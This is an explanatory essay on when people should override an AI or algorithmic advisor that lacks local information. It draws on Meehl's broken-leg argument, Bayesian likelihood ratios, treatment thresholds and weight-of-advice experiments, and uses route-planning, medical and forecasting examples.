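# When humans should override an AI advisor that may lack local information

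## An advisor that is usually right but does not see everything

Suppose a route planner sends a driver down a valley road that a neighbour has just said is flooded. The planner uses maps, speed limits and the movements of thousands of phones, and on an ordinary day it finds a quicker route than the driver would. This morning the driver has one fact that the planner lacks, and it outweighs all the rest, so taking the hill road seems clearly right. Most cases are less clear. The neighbour may be thinking of last week's flood or a different road, and a driver who abandons the planner's route whenever somebody mentions water will spend a lot of time on detours.

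Software recommends treatments to doctors and scores job applicants for managers, and members of the public ask chatbots whether to call an ambulance for a headache. The software is often more accurate on average than the person using it, but the person makes the final decision.

An *advisor* is a person, formula or AI system that recommends an answer or action but does not make the decision. In experiments on advice, psychologists call the person who receives the advice and decides the *judge*. An *override* is a decision that departs from the advisor's recommendation. *Shared information* is the facts that both sides use, such as the road map. *Local information* is a fact with predictive value that the decision-maker has and the advisor does not use. Many papers call it private information, although it need not be secret or even nearby. A *blind spot* is a kind of fact or situation that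 the advisor cannot take into account. A planner that receives no flood reports always has a blind spot for floods, but the driver has local information only on the morning when the neighbour reports one.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) formalizes this situation. Let $X$ be the facts that the algorithm uses, $U$ the facts that only the person may have, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ the outcomes of acting and of not acting. With all the facts, one should act when $E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X,U]\ge 0$. Without $U$, the best an algorithm can do is act when $E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X]\ge 0$, which averages over the possible values of $U$. The valley road is faster on average across dry and wet mornings, so the planner's recommendation is the best one available from $X$, even though it is wrong on a wet morning like today.

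### How an advisor comes to lack a fact

Some facts never become data because nobody records them. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use the example of a physician who notices during a consultation that the patient looks fatigued. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) likewise notes that a physician may know things that structured health records do not capture. An advisor that works from the record alone cannot use such facts, however well it reads the record.

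Other facts were in the data but are no longer true, as with the flooded road. Similarly, a shop's demand forecast may be based on two years of sales when the competitor across the street closed on Monday. This kind of local information tends to be useful only briefly. After a few days the new customers show up in the sales figures and the forecast adjusts, so a manager who keeps adding the same correction will count the closure twice.

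A situation can also be so rare that the training data contains no examples of it, or too few for a model to learn from. The advisor may then have an accurate description of the case and lack only information about how such cases turn out. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in the meetings where cancer specialists agree on treatment, reports that AI struggled with rare subtypes of sarcoma, a group of cancers of bone and soft tissue.

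However, the rarity of a situation is a weaker reason to distrust an AI advisor than it seems. Weather forecasting is a good test, because forecasts matter most when the weather goes beyond anything on record. An earlier assessment by Zhang and colleagues found that three AI weather models underestimated how often, and by how much, heat, cold and wind records would be broken. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer AI systems that forecast a range of possible outcomes instead of one. It compared them with the leading physics-based ensemble on the weather of 2022, using local records from 1979 to 2021. The AI systems did better on heat and cold at almost every lead time and almost every margin beyond the old record. Their advantage on wind faded as the records became more extreme and the lead times longer. Part of their lead on heat came from the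 physics-based system forecasting too many extreme records, so the comparison slightly favors the AI systems. Still, the lack of a precedent is not enough to show that an AI forecast is wrong.

An advisor can also lack facts that the user knows but does not mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to assess medical scenarios as if at home, some with the help of a chatbot. The three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the user's first message held only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user added further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One user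 seems to have held a detail back on purpose, to check the model's suggestions against it.

Users' omissions explain only part of that gap. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of the conversations, so much of the loss came later, when users left a correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are also old, and a newer one may ask better questions. But a layperson who does not know which symptom matters has little reason to mention it, and a better model solves that problem only if it asks about the symptom.

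Finally, the missing fact may concern what the user wants. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes a hypothetical treatment that can make the fingers or limbs swell. A pianist, a professional runner and a teacher would almost certainly regard that risk differently. Knowing that a patient is a pianist helps predict how bad swelling would be for them, though not whether it will happen, so a preference can count as local information. The oncology review describes a case where this matters in practice. AI consistently recommended more aggressive treatment than the human teams did, and the teams more often took quality of life into account.

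These categories overlap. If the route planner accepts reports from drivers, the flood is both a recent change and something the user has not mentioned.

### Missing facts, faulty reasoning and other aims

A recommendation may be wrong because the advisor lacks a fact, handles the facts badly, or serves somebody else's purposes. Supplying the fact is a rough way to check whether missing information is the problem. If the planner switches to the hill road once the driver reports the flood, it lacked that information. If it has the report and still recommends the valley, something is wrong with its reasoning or its aims.

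Bean and colleagues found a clear case of faulty reasoning. Two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. No difference in the facts they supplied can explain the opposite advice. Other cases are harder to classify. The oncology review found that AI systems frequently recommend treatments that match the guidelines but ignore a reason why the particular patient should not have them. Whether the system lacked a fact or reasoned badly depends on whether the material it received included that reason.

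The advisor and the human may also have different aims. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models an advisor that uses its recommendation to move the final decision towards its own objective. An everyday example would be a route planner whose owner takes a commission from a toll road. McLaughlin and Spiess allow for a human decision-maker who does not share the objective of the algorithm's designer, and they treat this separately from having private information. An override by such a person need not reflect any local fact.

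Each of these problems calls for a different response. If the planner doesn't know that a stretch of road is flooded, the driver can avoid that stretch and still rely on the planner for the rest of the journey. If the planner's reasoning is erratic, the driver has reason to give less weight to everything it recommends, even where the driver has no special knowledge. If the planner earns a commission from a toll road, the driver should be suspicious mainly of recommendations that lead there.

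### Why better advisors sharpen the question

A person can improve on a weak advisor by reading the shared information better and by adding facts of their own. As AI improves, the first advantage goes away. Forecasting offers one sign of this. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20.03 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points, which is well within chance ($p = 0.935$). This does not prove that the two teams are equal, and four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot, but the professionals no longer have a clear lead as a team. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, on its own benchmark. It came to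 a similar view in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Questions in such contests mostly concern public events, on which neither side has much local information, so they mainly test how well each side uses what both can look up. A driver facing a flooded road, or a doctor with a patient in the room, has local information that an AI advisor may lack.

Amin and colleagues model the world as a large pool of equally informative cues. The AI can reach some of them, such as test results, but not others, such as certain things a doctor observes on the spot. A more capable AI extracts more of the cues within its reach. In an invented example with 100 cues, the AI can reach 70, and a person holds 30, including 20 that the AI could reach and 10 that it could not. The table assumes that the person and the AI start with no other knowledge and combine their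 cues perfectly.

| | Weak AI | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cues the AI extracts | 14 | 70 |
| Of these, cues the person already holds (on average) | 4 | 20 |
| Cues the person can add | 26 | 10 |
| Share of the added cues that lie in the AI's blind spots | 38% | 100% |
| Reduction in error variance from adding the person's cues | 65% | 12.5% |

So the person can add less in total, but blind-spot facts make up a larger share of what they can add. The set of blind-spot facts can also change. For example, if someone fits flood sensors to the valley road and connects them to the planner, the neighbour's warning is no longer local information.

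The 12.5% is an average, and the analysis behind it assumes that the cues are roughly comparable in strength. The flooded road violates that assumption because the flood outweighs the other cues. Psychologists call this a broken-leg case, meaning a rare, plain fact that the formula leaves out and that makes its prediction clearly wrong. An expert may add a great deal to a strong advisor on the few days when such a fact comes up, even if they have nothing to add on most days.

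Two independent sources of evidence can be far more informative together than either is alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI draw on different evidence, and each detects 70% of true cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy people. The probability of disease is 6.5% after one positive finding and 83.1% after two. If both had read the same X-ray, the second finding would have added little.

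People and models seem to rely on much of the same information. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared human and language-model predictions on forecasting and social-science benchmarks and found that their errors were positively correlated, meaning that the two tended to miss in the same direction. Telling the model to concentrate on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Byun and Wilder also show that if the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, a person who is unsure how good the AI is can still use it in a way that is guaranteed to help, provided its predictions carry at least a known minimum of signal. If the errors are positively correlated, that guarantee holds only when the AI is good enough and the person's own judgement poor enough to make up for the overlap.

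Local information does not guarantee people a permanent role in decisions. Amin and colleagues model a person who treats the AI's recommendation as independent of their own knowledge and therefore counts the shared facts twice. If AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, the model ends with the AI deciding alone in every domain, even where the person has facts the AI cannot reach. The result applies to a simplified person who never learns what the AI has already taken into account. Still, it shows that having local information is not enough, and that the person must also use it without losing the benefit of the rest of the advice.

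### Two opposite errors

A person with an imperfect advisor can go wrong by following a recommendation they should override or overriding one they should follow. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes both errors. People rely too heavily on automated systems and fail to detect wrong outputs, and people who trust the system too little, or themselves too much, override accurate ones. The same group of people can make both errors. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports an experiment in which participants followed the algorithm too closely when their own information was valuable and deviated too far from it when that information was not.

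If people override an AI advisor more often, they tend to catch more of its errors but also to reject more of its good advice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. The cues are noisy, so the person needs some threshold of suspicion at which to act. Suppose an advisor makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. A suspicious user catches 40 of the 50 but also rejects 190 of the 950 good ones, which leaves 200 mistakes. A more reluctant user catches only 20 and rejects 19 good ones, which leaves 49. Someone who never overrides makes 50. With an advisor this accurate, overriding saves the reluctant user only one mistake, even on the generous assumption that every justified override leads to the right choice.

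Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the user has to get better at telling the two kinds of case apart, for instance by learning whether the planner receives flood reports. The right threshold also depends on how much harm each error does, because one can be far worse than the other. An unnecessary detour over the hill may take ten minutes, while driving into floodwater can kill. A driver who heeds every neighbour's flood warning may therefore have a sensible policy even if most of the detours turn out to be unnecessary.

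## When a local fact justifies an override

The psychologist Paul Meehl addressed this problem in a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* He had already reviewed about twenty studies that compared simple formulas with clinicians' predictions about patients, students and prisoners. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. Clinicians replied that a formula cannot account for exceptional cases, and Meehl accepted that such cases exist. For example, if a formula predicts very accurately whether a professor will go to the cinema on a Friday night, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg, people should override the formula's prediction.

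Meehl named four features that make that case so easy. A broken leg is an objective fact that anyone can check. It almost certainly keeps a person from going to the cinema. It does so whatever the person's age, temperament or taste in films. And nobody needs a doubtful theory to predict this effect.

When a clinic discusses what patient Jones will do next, by contrast, the reason for setting the formula aside is usually an interpretation of Jones's behavior. Two clinicians may interpret the same behavior differently, and predicting from either interpretation requires a psychological theory that may be false. In *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout quote with approval Meehl's advice to depart from a well-tested formula when the situation is "as clear as a broken leg; otherwise, very, very seldom".

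In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) reduce the contrast to two near certainties: that the fact is true and that it has the expected effect. The broken leg has both, while most reasons for overriding a prediction about human behavior have neither. In the flooded road case, the water would stop a car about as reliably as a hip cast keeps someone from going to the cinema, but the driver has only the neighbor's word that the road is flooded.

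Overriding "very, very seldom" still allows some overrides. Grove and Meehl point out that each exceptional fact may be rare, but there are many different ones, and together they can affect a sizeable share of cases. Bishop and Trout also allow overrides in cases less obvious than a broken leg, if the expert relies on a theory that has predicted well and can apply it well. They expect the expert's advantage to be temporary, since someone can usually build the expert's knowledge into a better formula. In business forecasting, *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) gives a supply shortage and a planned promotion as examples of broken legs, although a forecaster can respond to those by adjusting the forecast rather than rejecting it.

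### How strong the fact has to be

Most local facts are weaker than a broken leg and stronger than a hunch, so it helps to have a way of weighing them. Take a yes-or-no choice, where rejecting the recommendation means taking the only alternative. Let $R$ mean that the recommendation is right, $X$ the facts the advisor has used, and $U$ the local fact. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the recommendation is right once the local fact is in:

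$$P(R\mid X,U)=\frac{P(U\mid R,X)\,P(R\mid X)}{P(U\mid X)}$$

The same formula holds for "not $R$". Dividing one by the other removes the term $P(U\mid X)$ and leaves a simple rule about odds:

$$\frac{P(R\mid X,U)}{P(\text{not }R\mid X,U)}=\frac{P(R\mid X)}{P(\text{not }R\mid X)}\times\frac{P(U\mid R,X)}{P(U\mid \text{not }R,X)}$$

The final odds that the recommendation is right are the advisor's odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio* of the local fact. This ratio is how often such a fact turns up when the recommendation is right, divided by how often it turns up when the recommendation is wrong.

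Suppose the advisor is 75% confident in its recommendation, which is odds of 3 to 1, and that wrongly following it and wrongly overriding it are equally bad. If the local fact is six times as common when the recommendation is wrong, the ratio is 1/6. The odds fall to 1 to 2, so the probability that the recommendation is right is 0.33 and the person should override it. If the fact is only twice as common when the recommendation is wrong, the ratio is 1/2. The odds fall to 3 to 2, so the probability is 0.60, which is lower than before but still high enough that the person should follow the advice.

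A fact that reverses one recommendation may be too weak to reverse another:

| Advisor's confidence | Odds | Ratio needed to reverse the choice | Probability left after a ratio of 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 to 1 | below 2/3 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 3 to 1 | below 1/3 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | below 1/9 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | below 1/19 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | below 1/99 | 0.94 |

As an advisor becomes more accurate, and rightly more confident, fewer local facts are strong enough to overturn its prediction, but a broken leg still is. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the broken-leg story with a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. If a hip cast is a thousand times as common among people who stay at home, learning that the professor is wearing one lowers the odds of a cinema trip from 9:1 to 9:1,000, a probability of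 under 1%.

The rule uses the advisor's stated confidence, so it is safe only if the advisor is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose an advisor reports 75% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. The true starting odds are 1.5 to 1, so the weak fact with a ratio of 1/2 now lowers the probability that the advisor is right to 0.43 and reverses the choice. If the advisor gives no confidence, the user can use its success rate in similar cases instead.

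Philosophers argue about whether a person should weigh such facts at all when the advisor is the better judge. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) uses the term "AI preemptionism" for the view that a reliable AI's output should replace the user's own reasons, because mixing in a less reliable person's judgment tends to lower accuracy. Lange instead defends treating the output as one strong reason among others. The user normally defers to it, but withholds or revisits that deference in certain circumstances, such as when they have reasons the AI plausibly did not consider.

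The odds rule is a compromise between the two sides. The user sets aside their own reading of the shared information, as a preemptionist would recommend, because the advisor's odds already cover those facts, but still counts the local fact. A new reason only justifies reconsidering the advice, however, and with a ratio of 1/2 against advice at 0.75, the user still reaches the same choice.

### Facts the advisor has partly used

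The likelihood ratio has to be conditional on the information the advisor already used. This condition is easy to overlook, and doing so makes a local fact seem like stronger evidence than it is.

Imagine that the planner has rainfall data but no flood reports, and that the neighbor tends to warn people about the valley whenever it has rained hard. Over 1,300 mornings, the counts are as follows:

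| | Valley road was better | Hill road was better |
|---|---|---|
| Wet mornings | 240 | 80 |
| ...on which the neighbor gave a warning | 84 | 56 |
| Dry mornings | 960 | 20 |
| ...on which the neighbor gave a warning | 36 | 4 |

Across all mornings, the neighbor gave a warning on 120 of the 1,200 when the valley was better (10%) and on 60 of the 100 when it was not (60%). That looks like a likelihood ratio of 1/6. On a wet morning the planner is 75% confident in the valley, since the valley was better on 240 of the 320 wet mornings. A driver who hears a warning and applies the 1/6 ratio lowers the probability that the valley is better to 33% and takes the hill road.

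But the rain is already the reason the planner's confidence is only 75%. On wet mornings the neighbor gave a warning 35% of the time when the valley was fine and 70% of the time when it was not, so the correct ratio is 1/2. The valley was the better road on 84 of the 140 wet mornings with a warning, or 60%. The driver has counted the rain twice, once through the planner and once through the neighbor. Amin and colleagues' simplified decision-maker makes the same mistake.

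Users can also err in the other direction. Lange suggests that because AI systems succeed so often, users may assume the AI has already taken their own reasons into account. A driver who thinks "it must know about the flood" is in effect setting the ratio to 1 and ignoring the warning. To avoid both errors, the driver needs to know what information the planner uses, which is often harder to find out than whether the road is wet.

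### When one mistake is much worse than the other

So far both mistakes have counted equally. Suppose instead that the valley road saves 20 minutes if it is passable, and that driving into an impassable stretch is as bad as losing 3,000 minutes, counting damage, danger and delay. If $p$ is the probability that the road is passable, the valley road is worth taking when $20p > 3000(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above about 99.3%.

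Doctors use the same calculation to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the classic version, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced in the 1970s. If $B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $H$ the net harm of treating someone who does not, treatment is worthwhile above the probability

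$$P_t=\frac{1}{1+B/H}$$

With $B=20$ and $H=3000$, this gives the driver's 99.3%.

With a threshold this high, a fact can justify an override even when the advice is still very probably right. Suppose the planner's data put the chance that the valley is passable at 99.8%. A warning with a ratio of 1/6 lowers that to 98.8%, so the road is almost certainly open, but the driver still should not simply drive down it.

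Even a strong local fact can fail to justify an override when wrongly rejecting the recommendation would do much more harm than wrongly following it. In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) calculated treatment thresholds for fever patients in rural Burkina Faso. They put the risk of death from the treatment at a cautious 1 in 10,000 and the excess risk of death from untreated malaria at 3.7% for children under five. Counting deaths alone, a young child is worth treating whenever the probability of malaria is above 0.3%. In the rainy season, the probability for a feverish child was about 63%. Suppose an advisor recommends treatment, but a nurse knows something that lowers the odds of malaria by a factor of 20. The probability falls to about 8%, so the child most likely does not have malaria, but the nurse should still treat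 the child because 8% is well above the threshold.

A patient's preferences can also justify an override. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how heavily the patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. In their formula the threshold rises in proportion, so a patient who minds the side effects twice as much should want twice the probability of disease before accepting treatment. A pianist who might lose the use of their fingers can therefore agree with every probability an AI advisor reports and still be right to turn down its recommendation, because this local fact raises the threshold without changing the probabilities.

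### Stopping to check

The driver may be able to ask someone at the bottom of the hill to check the road, rather than choosing between trusting the planner and trusting the neighbor.

Suppose a reliable check takes 10 minutes, after which the driver takes the valley if it is open and the hill if it is not. Compared with going straight over the hill, checking saves $20p-10$ minutes on average. The table compares the three options, counting the hill road as zero and starting the planner from 99.8%. In the last row, the driver has glimpsed what looks like water across the road, with a ratio of 1/1,000.

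| Local fact | Chance the valley is passable | Take the valley | Check first | Take the hill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | **+14.0** | +10.0 | 0 |
| Weak warning (1/2) | 99.6% | +7.9 | **+9.9** | 0 |
| Stronger warning (1/6) | 98.8% | −15.9 | **+9.8** | 0 |
| Apparent water on the road (1/1,000) | 33% | −1,995 | −3.3 | **0** |

Checking is the best option whenever the probability lies between 50% and about 99.7%. The weak warning therefore justifies a check, although it would not have justified an override if the driver could only choose between the two roads. The range narrows as the check takes longer, and it disappears at about 19.9 minutes, when the check uses up nearly all the time that the shortcut could save.

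The idea of two thresholds with a zone for testing between them comes from medicine, where *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived it for doctors who could withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. Errors in medical tests also narrow the zone, since a test is not worth waiting for if its result could not change the decision. Bisoffi and colleagues found that the best choice with the same rapid malaria test depended on the patient's age and the season. Leaving costs aside, they concluded that feverish children under five should be treated without a test. Patients aged five or over should get neither the test nor treatment in the dry season, when malaria caused only 1.7% of their fevers. In the rainy season it caused 25.1%, which fell between the thresholds of 3% and 60.9%, so testing was best. Once the researchers included the price of the test and the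 drugs, testing was no longer worthwhile for this group in the rainy season either.

This suggests that someone with an AI advisor should usually verify a moderately worrying local fact, if verifying is quick. Checking can settle the fact itself, which is the weaker of Grove and Meehl's two near certainties. The driver has little doubt about what floodwater does to a car, and a phone call can settle whether there is any. Checking would help much less in the clinic's discussion of Jones, where the theory is in doubt as well as the fact.

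### How often overriding can pay

A person may judge each case as sensibly as they can and still override too often. Suppose an advisor is right in 75 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a person overrides 30 of its recommendations. If the advisor was wrong in 12 of those 30, the overrides correct 12 errors and replace 18 right answers with wrong ones. Correct decisions fall from 75 to $75+12-18=69$.

This person has some information about where the advisor fails, because 12 of the 30 recommendations they overrode were wrong, and a random pick of 30 would be expected to include only 7 or 8 wrong ones. But they override too many recommendations. Overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. With more than two possible answers, even that may not be enough, because the person may replace one wrong answer with another.

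An advisor's accuracy limits how often people should override it to get more answers right. An advisor that is right 75 times in 100 makes 25 errors, so a person who overrides it more than 50 times will be less accurate than the advisor, even if they catch every error. The limit is 10 overrides for an advisor that is right 95 times and 2 for one that is right 99 times. In practice the limit will be lower, because nobody catches every error.

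The share of overrides that must be correct depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the flooded-road example, a driver loses 20 minutes by taking a needless detour and 3,000 by wrongly trusting the shortcut, so avoiding the valley is worthwhile even if only 1 detour in 150 turns out to have been necessary. A supervisor who judges drivers by how often they picked the faster road would conclude that they override far too often.

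Grove and Meehl use the more-than-half condition to argue that clinicians' overrides usually fail. The clinician and the formula are equally accurate in the cases where they agree, so a clinician who was right in most of the cases where they disagree would be more accurate overall. But only 8 of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl collected favored the clinician, while 64 favored the formula and 64 came out about even.

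That is good evidence about disagreements in general but, as Grove and Meehl acknowledge, weaker evidence about overrides that rest on a local fact. Many disagreements arise because the clinician weighs the shared information badly or inconsistently, and these could outweigh a smaller number of sound broken-leg overrides. If so, telling clinicians never to override would remove the good overrides and do nothing about the bad ones. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of override. Real overrides have a more varied record than their argument suggests, and *Man and machine* (2026) cites a study in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations.

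### Why formulas win on average

Recht, a computer scientist, argues that formulas succeed almost automatically in these studies because of how Meehl set up the comparison. The question has few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or not, the information is machine-readable, and the score is an average over many cases.

Under those conditions, everyone with the same recorded data $x$ must get the same prediction $p$. Let $q_x$ be the share of that group for whom the outcome occurs, and $S(p,y)$ the penalty for predicting $p$ when the result is $y$, where $y$ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. The group's average penalty is

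$$q_xS(p,1)+(1-q_x)S(p,0)$$

The best prediction $p$ depends only on the scoring method and the group's rate $q_x$. If the penalty is the squared error, the best $p$ is $q_x$. If the score counts correct answers, the best choice is whichever outcome is more common in the group. A statistical formula applies past rates consistently, which brings it close to the best possible score, and a person who knows the rates and does the same will also come close. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of score determines which method will win.

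The derivation proves slightly less than "almost automatically" implies. It identifies the ideal rule for the recorded data, but a real formula may be based on too few cases to estimate the rates, or on rates that have since changed. Recht mentions both problems and notes that some medical risk scores go unchanged for decades although they lose accuracy within years. The evidence that real formulas tend to beat clinicians comes from the studies.

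An AI advisor's prediction can't account for local information the advisor doesn't have. If a professor has a broken leg and the data don't record it, the advisor makes the same prediction for that professor as for the healthy ones. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) concludes that whether human judgment can improve the best available algorithm often matters more than whether people beat an algorithm on average.

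Extra information doesn't guarantee a better prediction. In most of the studies Grove and Meehl reviewed, the clinicians had all the formula's information and more. In one, from 1943, counselors predicted new college students' grades. The formula used only an aptitude score and the high-school record. The counselors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men. But hobbies and interview impressions are far less decisive than a broken leg, so the result is little evidence of how the counselors would have used a fact like that.

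Recht's other objection is that patients care about what happens to them, and a doctor or trial judge may consider benefits that the score does not count. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) similarly notes that the research itself compares the accuracy of predictions and leaves out other things that matter to patients' welfare.

Averages still matter in a single case. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette once and can choose between a revolver with one live round in six chambers and one with five. The odds matter to his choice even though he will play only once. It is harder to decide which average to use. Meehl's own chance of dying within a year could be estimated from the average for white men of 75, but the estimate rose when he included his damaged heart valve and fell when he added his daily five-mile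 walk. A local fact moves the case into a narrower group, for which there are often no records.

Meehl's answer was to count how often a clinician has been right when saying that a case is different. This is sound advice for frequent overrides, but the numbers build up slowly. A person with 12 correct overrides out of 30 might have a true success rate anywhere from about 25% to 58%, so even 30 cases cannot show whether that person is right more than half the time. There will never be a tally for a fact that comes up once in a career, but a broken leg does not need one because it has the same effect on everyone. Nobody has counted how many professors in hip casts go to the cinema on Fridays, but people have seen what a broken leg does in every other part of life.

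## How much weight people give to human and machine advice

Psychologists have a standard method for measuring how far people follow advice. In a judge-advisor experiment, the judge first makes an estimate, for instance of a shop's sales next week. The judge then sees the advisor's estimate and gives a final one, which often earns a bonus if it is accurate. The *weight of advice* is how far the judge moved, as a share of the distance to the advice:

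$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

If a judge's first estimate is 100, the advice is 160 and the final estimate is 124, the judge has moved 24 of a possible 60, so the weight on the advice is 0.4. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it completely.

When the judge moves away from the advice, researchers usually record that as 0. A manager who sees a forecast of 160 and lowers their own from 100 to 90 gets the same score as one who ignored it. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, point out that this biases the results toward finding that people take advice, though such cases are uncommon.

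### When half is the right weight

Researchers often treat 0.5 as the ideal weight, on the assumption that judge and advisor are equally accurate and make independent errors. Suppose that both are right on average, that their errors have standard deviations $\sigma_J$ and $\sigma_A$, and that the errors have correlation $\rho$. If the judge gives the advice weight $w$, the variance of the final error is

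$$(1-w)^2\sigma_J^2+w^2\sigma_A^2+2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_J\sigma_A$$

and the weight that makes this smallest is

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_J^2-\rho\,\sigma_J\sigma_A}{\sigma_J^2+\sigma_A^2-2\rho\,\sigma_J\sigma_A}$$

| Judge's typical error | Best weight, independent errors | Best weight, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the advisor's | 0.20 | 0 |
| Equal to the advisor's | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 times the advisor's | 0.69 | 0.86 |
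| Twice the advisor's | 0.80 | 1.00 |

If the judge and the advisor are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5, whether or not their errors are independent. The judge gains less from averaging when the errors are more correlated. Averaging halves the error variance if the errors are independent, but reduces it by only a tenth if their correlation is 0.8.

When the advisor is more accurate, the best weight also depends on the correlation. In the bottom right cell, the judge's estimate amounts to the advisor's estimate plus extra noise, as it would if the judge knew only what the advisor knows and used it less well. Such a judge does best by adopting the advice. With a strong AI advisor and no local information, the right weight may therefore be close to 1, and a judge who moves only halfway toward the advice would still be underusing it.

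### Why people hold on to their first estimate

Bailey and colleagues combined 346 results from 129 datasets, covering 17,296 people, and found that people moved an average of 39% of the way from their own estimate toward the advice, a weight of 0.39. They moved 32% of the way when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The advice-taker's age, gender and culture made no detectable difference, although few participants were children or older adults. Some studies that found low weights appear to have gone unpublished, so the true average may be lower.

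The average weight of 0.39 is a poor guide to what people will do in any one setting, because almost none of the variation among the 346 results came from sampling error. When the advisor's description was neutral, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on matters of opinion or uncertain forecasts.

Psychologists disagree about why people underuse advice. One explanation is that people know their own reasons but cannot see the advisor's. This fits the finding that people take more advice when they know little about the subject or find the question hard. Another explanation is that people are overconfident and think they are better than the average advisor. The two explanations are hard to separate because someone who knows little about a subject has fewer reasons of their own and is usually less confident.

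Other explanations have less to do with accuracy. Following advice may threaten people's sense of independence, or they may weigh the risk of bad advice more heavily than the benefit of good advice. Bailey and colleagues favor the risk explanation for their finding that people gave neutrally described advisors little more weight than apparently poor ones. People also stick to an intuition while admitting that another answer is more likely to be correct. If that is common, better information about the advisor's accuracy will only partly solve the problem.

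Local information could also justify giving advice little weight. A manager who knows that the street outside the shop will be closed next week should keep a sales estimate that is lower than the advisor's. But participants guessing the distance between two cities rarely have such information, so it cannot explain much of the underuse in these experiments. It may explain more of the underuse at work, where people can know relevant facts that a researcher doesn't see.

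### The same advice under two labels

To test whether people distrust machines in particular, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) held the quality of the advice constant by giving everyone the same number and changing only its description. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw the advice "163 pounds", which was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and one pound below the truth. They gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was labelled as an algorithm's calculation from earlier estimates, and 0.30 when it was labelled as the average of those estimates.

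People also gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how attractive or funny one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues called this *algorithm appreciation*. They asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, with a chance to win $100 for accuracy, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

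People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still underuse the algorithm by a much larger margin. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen earlier participant, and the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314. People gave the single person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. The right weight is 0.5 for advice from one equally good guesser and about 0.997 for an average of 314 guesses, since the judge's own guess is only one of 315.

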